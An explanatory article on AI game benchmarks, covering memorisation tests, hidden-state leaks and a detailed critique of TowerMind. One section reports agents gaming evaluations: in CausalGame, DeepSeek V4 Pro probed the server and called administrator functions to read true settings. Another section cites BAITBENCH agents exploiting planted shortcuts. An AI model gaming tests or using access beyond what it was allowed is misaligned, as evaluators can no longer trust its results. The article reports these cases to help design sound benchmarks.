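*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* introduced sticky actions to counter memorised sequences of moves. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one with some probability, usually 25%. At that rate, if a memorised sequence needs 20 button changes at exact moments, all 20 will go through on time in only about 0.3% of attempts. An agent that responds to the screen can correct itself. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of two standard methods, Rainbow and DQN, but left Rainbow ahead.

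Sticky actions make the timing unpredictable but leave the levels unchanged, so Procgen generates new levels from random seeds. In its standard test, researchers train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on levels drawn from the full range. In the easy setting, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Some researchers exclude the training levels from the test, which is cleaner because the test then covers only levels the agent has not seen.

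*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, shows why training scores alone are not enough. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari, and most became competent at the first several. Their training scores alone would have suggested steady progress, but when the levels came in a random order drawn from the full range, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general.

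### The NetHack Challenge

Testing on new levels and over many games doesn't show whether a score is good for the effort involved. The results table also needs a hand-written program for comparison. The best demonstration is a 2021 competition described in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). Teams submitted 631 entries, which could be learned agents, hand-written programs or mixtures of the two. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games with rotating characters. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median game score.

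No entry won a game of NetHack, and hand-written programs took the top three places. The best, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track, which itself relied heavily on hand-written rules and used its neural network mainly for fighting. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) reported a ratio of more than four, perhaps because they compared AutoAscend with purely neural agents. They built a better neural agent but found that making it larger and giving it more data would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

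Programs hand-written by people who knew the game did much better in the competition than the neural entries. One of them, AutoAscend, had rules for when to eat, when to pray and which fights to avoid, and it kept a record of levels it had left. Without these programs for comparison, the competition would have looked like a major success for learning, because the best neural entry had improved on the previous year's baseline almost fivefold.

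The competition's ranking rule also affected how teams played. Because it used the median, teams concentrated on their weakest characters. Some kept these characters on the upper levels, where they were safer from monsters but often starved.

A scripted baseline is just as useful for language models. On an experimental *Leaderboard* for Rogue, an older dungeon game, the hand-written program Rog-O-Matic collected 923 pieces of gold in ten minutes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash collected 23 and Claude Haiku 4.5 collected 5. The exact ratio means little because these are the best of five attempts on a single dungeon and the time limit penalises slow models, but without Rog-O-Matic's score for comparison, 23 would have looked impressive.

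### The best NetHack results now

These are the strongest published results for each kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | Best result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | AutoAscend: game score of 5,300 | Median of 4,096 games |
| Reinforcement learning | Matthews and colleagues' agent: most consistent at reaching several early landmarks | Five training runs of 40 billion steps |
| Language model, standard BALROG harness | GPT-6 Astra: 20.6% progress | Best of 5 games |
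| Language model with a searchable log | GPT-5.6: 25.7% progress in a first game, 40.8% within five linked games | Best single games from 10 series |
| Language model that writes its own tools | Claude Opus 5.5: game score up from about 2,000 to 6,000 | Means of 30 early and 50 late games |

Opus 5.5's score of 6,000 is a mean and AutoAscend's 5,300 is a median, so the higher number is not enough to show that Opus has overtaken AutoAscend. A few very good games can pull a mean far above the median. One of Opus's ten games scored 25,822, which alone contributes nearly 2,600 points to its mean.

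GPT-5.6's 40.8% was its score in the best game of any series. Its best game per series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same model without the log. All five games in a series used the same seed, so the model could use what it had learned about that dungeon. Reusing the seed is a fair way to test memory between games, but the first game is a better guide to skill in a new dungeon.

Matthews and colleagues scored their agent by how much of the map it revealed, so its scores can't be converted into either of the other measures. The agent found the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon, about twice as often as the next best agent they trained.

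None of these agents is close to winning. Winning human games average 6.98 million points. The interface may be part of the reason, since ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that limits on observations and actions in the research version make much of the game inaccessible. Finding out which kind of agent is ahead would require running all five on the same new dungeons with the same characters, and publishing both the game score and BALROG progress for every game.

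## Memorised games and leaked game state

In the two-lane game, an agent that plays by the rules wins at most 89.6% of rounds on average, and its chance of winning 97 or more out of 100 is below 1%. If an agent wins 97, something other than good play probably helped it. It may have seen a published list of the test rounds during training, the software may be accidentally revealing the attacker's lane, or the agent may have found a way to make the scorer record wins it did not earn. Few games have a known maximum like this, so a designer usually has to check for each cause separately.

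### A famous map under fog

Suppose fog covers 16 regions, the enemy base is in one of them, and a scout can check one region per turn. An agent that knows nothing about the map needs between eight and nine turns on average to find the base. A language model that has read a guide may know that the base is always in the north-east corner, in which case it needs no turns. Both agents see the same fogged map, but the model starts out almost certain where the base is. Its win is evidence that it remembers the guide, but only weak evidence that it can scout.

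The fog of war still hides whatever changes from game to game, such as where the enemy's units have moved. A famous map can therefore work in a benchmark if the facts that the agent is supposed to discover change with each game. Varying other parts of the game helps less. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using randomisers, which could change the Pokémon a player starts with. That would disrupt a memorised series of battles, but a model that has memorised the map would still know where every road leads.

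### Tests for memorised play

Chess allows an unusually direct test of memorisation, because databases show which positions people have written about most. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. One set contained well-known positions, which had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another contained positions reached by ten random legal moves from each side, and the third contained positions with pieces placed at random. The table gives the share of illegal answers from both models at their lowest reasoning settings.

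| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random legal moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces scattered at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules for moving a piece are the same on every board, so a model that reliably applied them should not break them far more often on strange boards. GPT-5 did much better with moderate reasoning effort, but its average move still lost the equivalent of 3 pawns on scattered boards, compared with 0.12 in well-known positions (counting an illegal move as a loss of 10 pawns).

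Some of the drop may have other causes. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers were not valid chess notation, although Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the moves in a second notation. A scattered board may also be harder to play or to read from the line of letters and digits that the models received. Even so, random opening moves are an easy precaution. *HalluWorld* (2026) plays 14 of them from a real chess position before it questions a model about the board.

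Renaming the pieces takes even less work, but the results are harder to interpret. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit on a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30. Six of the smaller current models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. These are the shares of their moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

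| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |

Three models played slightly better when the game was disguised, perhaps because they wrote more reasoning before each move. The two that got worse may have been relying on memory, or they may have had trouble with the sums. A steady score doesn't rule out reliance on memory, because models often recognised the disguised game. Summaries of their reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe for 26% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's moves in the number game and 54% of GPT-OSS's.

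Changing a rule so that the remembered strategy loses is more informative. If three in a row lost the game instead of winning it, the moves of a model replaying ordinary tic-tac-toe would soon show that it was relying on memory. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses hidden rules that deliberately conflict with common game knowledge, and varies the visible situation between episodes while keeping the core rule. A model may also do worse because the altered game is harder, so a designer should run a search program that knows only the rules on both versions. If the program wins equally often in both and the model's win rate falls, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

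New maps test the same thing without changing the rules. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze moved Claude from an official Pokémon game to a fan-made one released in January 2026, keeping the harness the same. Hardly any guides to the new game can have been in Claude's training data. Its map isn't entirely new, though, because the player's base is inside a warehouse from the official *FireRed*.

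A designer can also ask the model what it knows. *OmniGameArena* (2026) shows models screenshots and asks them to recognise the game and describe its rules. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models about specific moments in adventure games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of knowing the games, while GPT-4o showed prior knowledge or invented an answer on 3 of 10 questions. GPT-4o still played worse, and in one case it knew what to do but failed to do it in the game.

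The text adventure Zork is a larger example. *TALES* (2025) strongly suspects that several models had trained on transcripts of people playing it, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mentioned the game by name in its reasoning. The best agents still earned less than half of the points. A low score on a famous game can therefore still be evidence of weakness, even though contamination is a reason to distrust a high one. If a recall test finds no sign that a model has memorised a game, that is only weak evidence that the game is uncontaminated, since the model may recognise a room when it gets there without being able to describe it beforehand.

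### How hidden state gets out

Leaks usually come from ordinary software conveniences. The table shows how several of them would reveal the attacker in a larger version of the two-lane game.

| Channel | What gives the attacker away | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | The list includes units under the fog | Build the list from visible units only |
| Error message | Shooting into the fog returns "no enemy there" for one lane and "out of range" for the other | Return the same message for every fogged cell |
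| Legal-move list | "Attack left" appears only when an enemy is there | List every order the player could try |
| Running score | Points arrive when a hidden enemy takes damage | Report the score at the end |
| Names and numbers | The map file is called "left_ambush" | Use random identifiers |
| Tools | The agent can open the save file or read the random seed | Run the game on a separate machine |

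In SMACv2, the list of legal moves leaked information about enemies that were meant to be hidden. Whether something counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark claims to test. In Pokémon Red, Park and colleagues openly give the model map information, its coordinates and a tool that finds and walks a route. This is reasonable for testing decisions, but the score can't show whether the model can find its way by sight.

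One check covers most of these channels. The designer sets up two games that should look identical to the agent, with the attacker on the left in one and on the right in the other. The designer then compares everything the software sends to the agent in each game. Any difference is a leak unless it comes from deliberate noise, which the designer can hold fixed. The comparison should include replies to failed orders, because many leaks appear only when the agent tries something it can't do.

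### PokeGym's separate evaluator

*PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the game state it uses for scoring out of the agent's prompt. It runs *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, a three-dimensional game with a movable camera, in an emulator. The agent receives only images. A separate program searches the game's memory for the map number, the character's coordinates and the quest markers, and uses them to decide whether the agent has succeeded.

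The benchmark has ten quests, each with three sets of instructions. The fullest set describes the steps and what to look for, such as a hotel owner "behind the reception desk". The next gives the steps without the visual cues, and the shortest gives only the goal. Every attempt starts from the same saved game and has a limit of 180 to 360 actions, depending on the task. Eight models made five attempts at each quest with each set of instructions. These are their success rates, averaged over navigation, interaction and mixed tasks.

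| Model | Steps and visual cues | Steps only | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 57% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57% | 49% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 60% | 37% | 46% |
| GLM-4.6V | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49% | 43% | 39% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so gaps of less than about 20 points could be due to chance, and most of the ranking is uncertain. Results differ more clearly between kinds of task. Given only the goal, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro completed every interaction task, while no model completed more than 55% of the navigation tasks or 40% of the mixed ones.

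The models often walked into obstacles and got stuck. Zhang and colleagues call recovery from this the main bottleneck, but their follow-up gives that only modest support. When the software moved a stuck GPT-5.2 three steps back, its success rate rose from 59% to 62%, which is too small a change to rule out chance. In another version, the software used coordinates hidden from the model to notify it that it was stuck, and success fell to 43%. Hidden state can evidently harm an agent that can't use it properly, so a leak won't always produce a suspiciously high score.

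PokeGym's isolation stops game state from leaking through the interface, but it doesn't prevent models from using memorised knowledge of the game. *Legends: Z-A* came out in October 2025, and later models are more likely to have been trained on guides to it.

### Agents that read the scenario's name

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents a leak that agents exploited. In the game, an agent divides protection among seven parts of a drone. The agent can test up to 200 drones in ten batches, but it can inspect only the survivors and must work out why the others were lost. It then submits one design, which the software tests on 1,000 drones.

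Some of the agents' final reports seemed suspiciously well informed. Chen and colleagues traced this to the interface, which returned the scenario's internal name. One name contained "trap" and "env_shift", and an agent concluded from it that conditions would change between the practice and the final test. Under one harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro listed every address on the game's server and called administrator functions that returned the true settings. In some sessions it also tried to reset the game after a failed submission.

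The leak affected 13 models, which repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of their final reports. In those trials, the drones' average survival rate was 18.5 percentage points higher than after the repair. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% with the leak and 66% without it. The best possible designs survive 78% to 85% of the time, so anyone comparing the results with this ceiling would have noticed the problem without reading a report. The ceiling also suggests that the name alone doesn't explain GLM-5.1's result, since a hint can't raise survival above the best design's rate.

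The researchers masked the name, blocked the agents' access to the administrator functions and collected their main results again. A list of permitted requests, with an alarm for anything else, would have caught the probing on the first day. A flawed scorer needs a different fix. The hallucinating NetHack agent that seemed to find the Oracle passed a check based on how a monster looked. A check that read the monster's true type from the game's memory, much as PokeGym reads quest markers, would not have counted those games as successes.

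Telling agents not to cheat has limited effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks rather than games, and found that seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private test games | Training on the test, or tailoring a harness to it | Outsiders can't check the games or the scoring |
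| A new private engine | Using guides to a known game | Building it, with fewer people to find its bugs |
| Fresh random maps | Remembering layouts or sequences of moves | Uneven difficulty, and some maps may be unwinnable |
| Games generated from a description language | Remembering both rules and layouts | Many generated games may be trivial or broken |

A model can still use what it has learned elsewhere when a game has a new engine. Ricci acknowledges that a model could bring general strategy to Age of LLM's custom game. If the generator behind random maps or generated games stays the same, models may also learn its patterns. *EMemBench* (2026) points out this weakness in its own generated questions.

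GVGAI-LLM uses games written in a description language. A game in this language consists of its rules and one or more level layouts (*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, 2026). A rule might make a key disappear when the player touches it, and a layout is a grid of characters. Changing a few lines makes a new game, which the same engine can run and score. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) translates the rules into plain English for the model and shows it the current grid at every step.

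The collection has 118 games, but only GPT-4o-mini played them all. It won about 10% of its attempts and never won 477 of the 540 levels. The comparison of nine models covers six games with five levels each. These games were already public, and many of the 118 imitate well-known arcade titles, so the results don't show how well newly generated games would prevent memorisation.

Two of the six games are versions of Sokoban with the same rules, one with generated levels and the other with levels by human designers. They show that generated levels can differ greatly in difficulty from human-made ones.

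| Player | Generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 56% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 52% | 0% |
| Tree-search program | 40% | 0% |

The human-made levels have been public since the 1990s, yet the models did far worse on them than on the new levels. The search program, which has no memory of published solutions, also scored lower on them, so the likely reason is that these levels are harder. This difficulty could have hidden any benefit from memorisation, so comparing the models' scores on old and new levels is not enough to tell whether memorisation helped. Li and colleagues also ran search programs on the other games. One won 56% of its Boulder Dash attempts, while every language model lost all of its attempts. Designers can use such programs to discard levels that are impossible to win or that random moves can solve.

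Private tests are the hardest for outsiders to verify. They also lose some secrecy whenever a model plays them through its company's servers, which is why ARC-AGI-3 keeps its semi-private games separate from a fully private set. An organiser can publish a digital fingerprint of the private games before testing and release some of the games after retiring them. Anyone can then confirm that the released games match the fingerprint, rerun them and look for leaks. Until then, only an outside auditor with access to the games and logs can check the test independently.

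## One benchmark checked step by step: TowerMind

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built TowerMind to test planning in language models with less computation than StarCraft II requires. It is a tower-defence game in which enemies walk along fixed roads towards the player's base and the player builds towers beside the roads to stop them. TowerMind has fog of war, three forms of observation, a human baseline and trained agents, so most of the checks described so far apply to it.

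### The game and its results

The map is a square, six units on each side, and towers can stand only on marked sites. Archer towers shoot single enemies on the ground or in the air, magician towers damage every ground enemy in a small area, and knight towers send out up to three knights. The player also directs a hero, calls in two free knights every ten seconds, and collects coins that appear at random places. Each enemy that gets through takes one of the base's 20 lives, and the score is the number of lives lost.

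The agent can receive the game as a 512 by 512 pixel image, as JSON text, or as an array of 759 numbers taken from the same data as the text. Each action consists of two coordinates and one of 12 action types, such as building an archer tower, selling a tower, moving the hero or doing nothing. The agent acts once every 0.32 seconds of game time. The game follows the standard Gym interface and advances only when the agent submits an action, so slow models aren't penalised.

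Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 played five games on each of five levels, once with text alone and once with text and an image. A normalised score of 0 means the base lost every life, and 1 matches the average of five human experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average with text alone, at 0.38, and GPT-4.1 had the best with text and image, at 0.42. Converting these scores back into lives makes them easier to picture:

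| Level | Roads | Tower sites | Enemies per wave | Lives left: experts | Lives left: Claude, text | Lives left: GPT-4.1, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 9.2 | 19.8 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 17.0 | 18.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both models scored 0.15 on level 5. The experts kept 16.6 lives on that level, so a score of 0.15 corresponds to about 2.5 lives left (0.15 × 16.6) and 17.5 lost.

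No TowerMind results for newer models seem to be public. The nearest recent test is the wave-defence mini-game in RTSGameBench, where Gemini 3.7 Flash won 77%, 43% and 13% of its games at the three difficulty levels and people won 100%, 80% and 60%. None of the other seven models Kim and colleagues tested won more than 27% at the easiest level. Defending against announced waves was evidently still hard for these 2026 models, but the mini-game has no fog and involves commanding an army, so its results can't show what a current model would score in TowerMind.

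### A cloud that also switches off towers

TowerMind's fog is a white cloud that drifts across the map. The prompt gives its size as roughly 3.5 by 1.7 units, so it covers at most about 17% of the map's 36 square units. According to Wang and colleagues, units and towers under the cloud disappear from all three forms of observation. Hidden enemies keep walking, while hidden towers, knights and heroes stop fighting.

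The paper reports only games with fog, so its results don't show how much the fog matters. Fog both hides information and disables the towers it covers. Separating these two effects would require a version in which covered towers stop firing but everything stays visible.

The disabled towers probably matter more. Towers choose their own targets, and the best places to build depend mainly on the roads, which the prompt lists in full. An agent needs the positions of individual enemies mainly to direct its hero and knights. If the cloud drifts evenly over the map, it also disables each tower for up to a sixth of the game, and the agent loses lives as a result, however well it reasons about what it can't see.

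The sample prompt in the paper contains only the current observation, the three before it and the actions taken. The oldest observation is 0.96 seconds old, and the cloud moves 0.19 units in that time. If the cloud lies lengthwise along a road, a clown, one of the 15 enemy types, needs seven seconds to cross 3.5 units of fog at its walking speed of 0.5 units a second. The agent makes about 22 decisions in those seven seconds. The last sighting of the clown drops out of the history after three decisions, so for most of the crossing the model has no record of having seen it.

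The model can still infer a good deal. The sample level has a single, almost straight road, 6.15 units long, and the prompt lists the enemies in the current wave (eight clowns) and every enemy's speed. If five clowns are in view and the base has lost no lives, the other three are dead, under the fog or yet to appear. An agent that remembered when a clown entered the cloud could predict when it would come out, unless a knight held it up, but a model that sees only the last second can't. On levels 3 to 5, where each enemy takes one of three or four roads at random, the model may also lose track of which road the enemy took.

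The harness discards nearly everything a model could remember, so a low score is weak evidence about the model's memory. Keeping a longer history or letting the model write notes would show whether this matters.

The game does let an agent give up health and time for information. The hero can cast a fire that burns for five seconds and cancels the fog while the cloud covers it. This uses 100 of the hero's 1,600 health, which it recovers in two seconds, so the main drawback is the time spent walking there. Logging when models cast the fire into the fog would directly test whether they look before they act.

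The sample may also leak hidden information. If the fog's coordinates mark its centre, one archer tower lies inside the stated 3.5 by 1.7 rectangle, yet the text still lists it. The software may have failed to remove a hidden tower, or the cloud, which is irregular, may not reach that spot. A quick test would be to place a tower in the middle of the cloud and check whether the JSON lists it.

### What the image added

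Wang and colleagues conclude that images improved the performance of every model except the two Llamas. As with BALROG, however, the results don't show whether any model could play from images alone, because the models had the full JSON in both conditions.

The gains are also small compared with the variation between games. GPT-4.1's average rose from 0.33 ± 0.10 to 0.42 ± 0.08, where the second figures are standard errors. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the errors on the averages, so it is safer to start from the errors it gives for each level. If $e_l$ is the standard error on level $l$ with text alone and $f_l$ the one with text and image, and all the games are independent, the standard error of the change in a model's average is

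$$\frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{5}\left(e_l^2+f_l^2\right)}$$

For GPT-4.1 this comes to 0.08, which gives a 95% margin of 0.16 on a gain of 0.09. The same calculation for all seven models gives:

| Model | Text | Text and image | Change (95% interval) | Valid action rate, text | Valid action rate, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | +0.09 (−0.07 to 0.24) | 0.86 | 0.75 |
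| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.41 | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.03 (−0.11 to 0.17) | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.21 | 0.26 | +0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01) | 0.24 | 0.18 |

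Only Llama 3.2 90B, which did worse with the image, has an interval that excludes zero. With five games per level, the intervals are probably a little too narrow. They could also be too wide, if each model played the same random seeds in both conditions and did well or badly on the same ones. But GPT-4.1's interval would exclude zero only if its paired results had a correlation of nearly 0.8, which seems unlikely because the games diverge as soon as the model's actions differ.

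The level-by-level results favour the image more. Across the four strongest models and five levels, the score was higher with the image in 17 of 20 cases, lower in two and the same in one. That would be very unlikely if the image made no difference and the cases were independent. They may not be independent, since an easier set of seeds in the image condition would have raised all four models' scores. Still, the image probably helped these models slightly. RTSGameBench reports a similar result for a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which won fewer duels without images.

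The reason the image helped is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that it gave the models information missing from the text, perhaps the exact outline of the cloud. The image may also just make the same facts easier to use, for example by showing at a glance which sites lie near a road. Pairing the text with a blank image, or with one from another moment, would help distinguish between these explanations.

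GPT-4.1's valid action rate fell by about 0.10 when it had the image, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.13, so this drop is real. Gemini's fell by about as much. A model can make more invalid actions and still lose fewer lives because the game ignores an invalid action and the model can try again 0.32 seconds later. Even at the lower rate, GPT-4.1 made about 135 valid actions a minute, while the human experts made between 40 and 110 actions in total.

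Wang and colleagues treat the valid action rate as a measure of hallucination, but it also depends on which actions a model picks. Doing nothing is always valid, and moving the hero and casting its fire are valid while the hero is alive. These are three of the 12 action types, which accounts for nearly all of the random agent's valid action rate of about 0.24. Sorting invalid actions by cause would be more informative, and it would be easy because the game already returns a different error code for each cause, such as too little gold or an occupied site.

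### Zeros and the difficulty rating

A level ends when the base loses its last life, so a model that loses in the first wave gets the same zero as one that loses near the end. Of the 70 average scores for language models on single levels, 22 are zero. On level 4 with text alone, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B both scored 0.00, even though the 72B model often issued orders that the game accepted (a valid action rate of 0.58) and the 7B model almost never did (0.01).

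If the logs still exist, the wave in which the base fell or the share of enemies stopped would distinguish these models without new games. Giving the base 100 lives instead of 20 would also distinguish them, and TowerMind lets researchers change such settings in a file.

The levels get harder in the intended order, for people as well as models. Wang and colleagues' difficulty rating is less convincing. It adds up the number of roads, tower sites and enemy types, the size of the waves and the scarcity of gold, each as a fraction of a limit. It leaves out fog and the enemies' speed and toughness, and it counts every extra tower site as added difficulty although the player can build on it. Levels 3 and 4 are rated 3.42 and 3.55, but the experts lost an average of 0.4 lives on level 3 and 1.8 on level 4. The two levels have the same number of roads, tower sites and enemy types. The main listed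 difference is that level 4 sends five more enemies per wave, which the formula evidently gives too little weight.

### Thirteen hours of practice against none

The human baseline comes from five people who had played tower-defence games before. They trained on TowerMind for 13 hours, using five levels outside the benchmark, and then played each benchmark level once. That is a careful way to measure what a skilled player can achieve. (The paper gives the level 1 average as 0.00 ± 0.20, which is impossible when nobody can score above 0. It has probably swapped that error with the 0.00 listed for level 2.)

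The language models had no practice games, so a score of 0.42 compares an untrained model with a trained person. People also used a mouse but had to play in real time, while the game waited for the models. Scores from the same five people in their first hour would be a useful addition. If novices also lost half their lives on level 1, the models' results there would look a good deal better.

The models are at another disadvantage because the prompt requires them to reply with only the JSON action. A model without private reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, can't reason in writing before it acts. It also can't save notes for later steps, because the history contains only observations and actions. If it decides to save up for an archer tower, it has to make that decision again a third of a second later, and again after that. This restriction is odd in a test of long-term planning, and it must account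 for part of the gap between models and people.

The paper doesn't make clear which Gemini model it tested. The main text names Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the appendix lists the same scores under Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from the year before. The difference matters because only 2.5 Pro reasons privately before it answers, which could have let it reason despite the JSON rule.

### Decoy sites

The best idea in TowerMind is probably its decoys, which are tower sites in levels 1 and 2 that are too far from the road for a tower to ever reach an enemy. The prompt includes enough information to identify them, but the models consistently built on them anyway. The decoys reveal a specific planning error that a win rate or a count of lives would never show, and a designer can add them to almost any map.

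However, the error may have a simpler cause than poor planning. The prompt lists an archer tower's range as 3.0, then explains in a separate list of tips that this number is a diameter, so the tower reaches only 1.5 units. If a site is two units from the road, a model that overlooked the tip would calculate that the tower reaches the road, when it falls half a unit short. Stating the reach as a radius in some games would show how many of the bad choices come from this misreading, and letting the model write out the distance before it answers would show how many come from the JSON rule.

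The cost of building on a decoy also depends on the level. On level 1, the player starts with 500 coins, enough for archer towers on all four sites, and gets a full refund for selling one, so building on a decoy is a small mistake that the model can undo. On level 2, the player starts with 120 coins, exactly the price of one archer tower, and gets no refund. A model that builds its first tower on a decoy loses all its starting coins. The paper describes this behaviour but doesn't report how often it occurred. Counts for each level would show whether the models were more careful when the mistake cost more.

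Wang and colleagues list other behaviours as signs that the models only half understood their actions, including casting the hero's fire when no enemies were around and sending knights to empty parts of the map. Some of these moves may have been sensible. The fire clears fog and can kill the player's own knights, for which the game pays 50 coins each, and knights sent to an empty area can pick up coins there. One would have to check for nearby fog, knights or coins before calling such moves mistakes. The paper also reports that the models left towers without upgrades despite having plenty of gold, which is harder to justify.

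### The trained agents

Wang and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning agents with two standard algorithms, Ape-X DQN and PPO. Each algorithm learned from images in some runs and from the array of 759 numbers in others, with three runs of 100 million steps. That many steps is about a year of continuous play if a step means one decision, or a little over three weeks if it means one tick of the game's clock. The agents had some success on the simpler levels but performed well below the human experts.

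They were tested on the same levels they had trained on. There were five levels according to the main text, but nine according to the appendix. Each level keeps the same roads, tower sites and waves in every game, while the random seed changes details such as damage, the position of coins and the road each enemy takes. An agent could therefore memorise good tower sites for each map, while the human experts had to defend maps they hadn't practised on.

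The agents also had a cruder set of actions. To limit the number of choices, the researchers divided the map into a 10 by 10 grid and let the agents act only at the centre of each cell. The centres are 0.6 units apart, but an order to build works only inside a square 0.5 units wide around the site. If a site's position is random relative to the grid, the chance that a centre falls inside its square is (0.5 / 0.6)², or about 69%. On level 5, that would leave about four of the 13 sites out of the agents' reach. Unless the designers placed the sites to avoid this, part of the gap between the agents and people has nothing to do with learning. The list of site coordinates would be enough to check. The image agents had another handicap, because they saw the screen shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, a sixteenth of the original number.

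### Runs that would settle the open points

Most of these questions take little time or computing power to answer, which is a strength of the benchmark. TowerMind needs 0.15 GB of disk space and no graphics card, while StarCraft II needs about 30 GB and a dedicated card. On a laptop, a game took about 7 minutes with text and 15 with images. One model can therefore play all five levels five times in about three hours with text, or just over six with images.

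| Extra run | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Fog on; covered towers disabled but visible; no fog | Whether the fog tests inference or just weakens the defence |
| A history of 50 steps, or notes the model can keep | Whether memory helps when the fog is on |
| Image with the rules but no live JSON; text with a blank image | Whether models can play by sight, and why the image helped |
| Reasoning allowed before the JSON answer | How much of the gap to people comes from the answer format |
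| A script that builds archer towers at the sites nearest the road | How much of a score takes any planning |
| Trained agents on new levels, with every site in reach | Whether they learned tower defence or five maps |

Five games per level would be enough to detect large effects, but not one as small as GPT-4.1's gain from images. Detecting a true gain of 0.09 with 80% probability would take about 32 games per level in each condition, or roughly 60 hours on one laptop.

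The script should come first, because it needs no model and almost no time, and it might keep as many lives on level 1 as Claude and GPT-4.1 did. The runs with current models should then use both the original five maps and new ones made in TowerMind's level editor, because the code has been public since January 2026 and newer models may have trained on it.

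## Comparing games with other tests of AI agents

TowerMind measures how well a model defends a base, but a company choosing a model usually wants to know whether it can do a job. Other benchmarks take their tasks from software development, office computing or customer service.

### What the other suites contain

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent an open-source project and a bug report, then runs unit tests on the agent's fix. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade code changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line on tasks such as compiling a program or configuring a server.

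OSWorld has 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that the agent receives screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text outline of what is on the screen. WebArena uses copies of websites such as shops and forums. In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. AgentBench combines eight environments of three types, according to *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026). One of these environments is a card game, so games and other test suites overlap.

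METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the model's successes:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If $h$ is eight hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

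| Suite | What is hidden | Opponent | Length | How success is checked | Human baseline | Main cost | Nearness to paid work |
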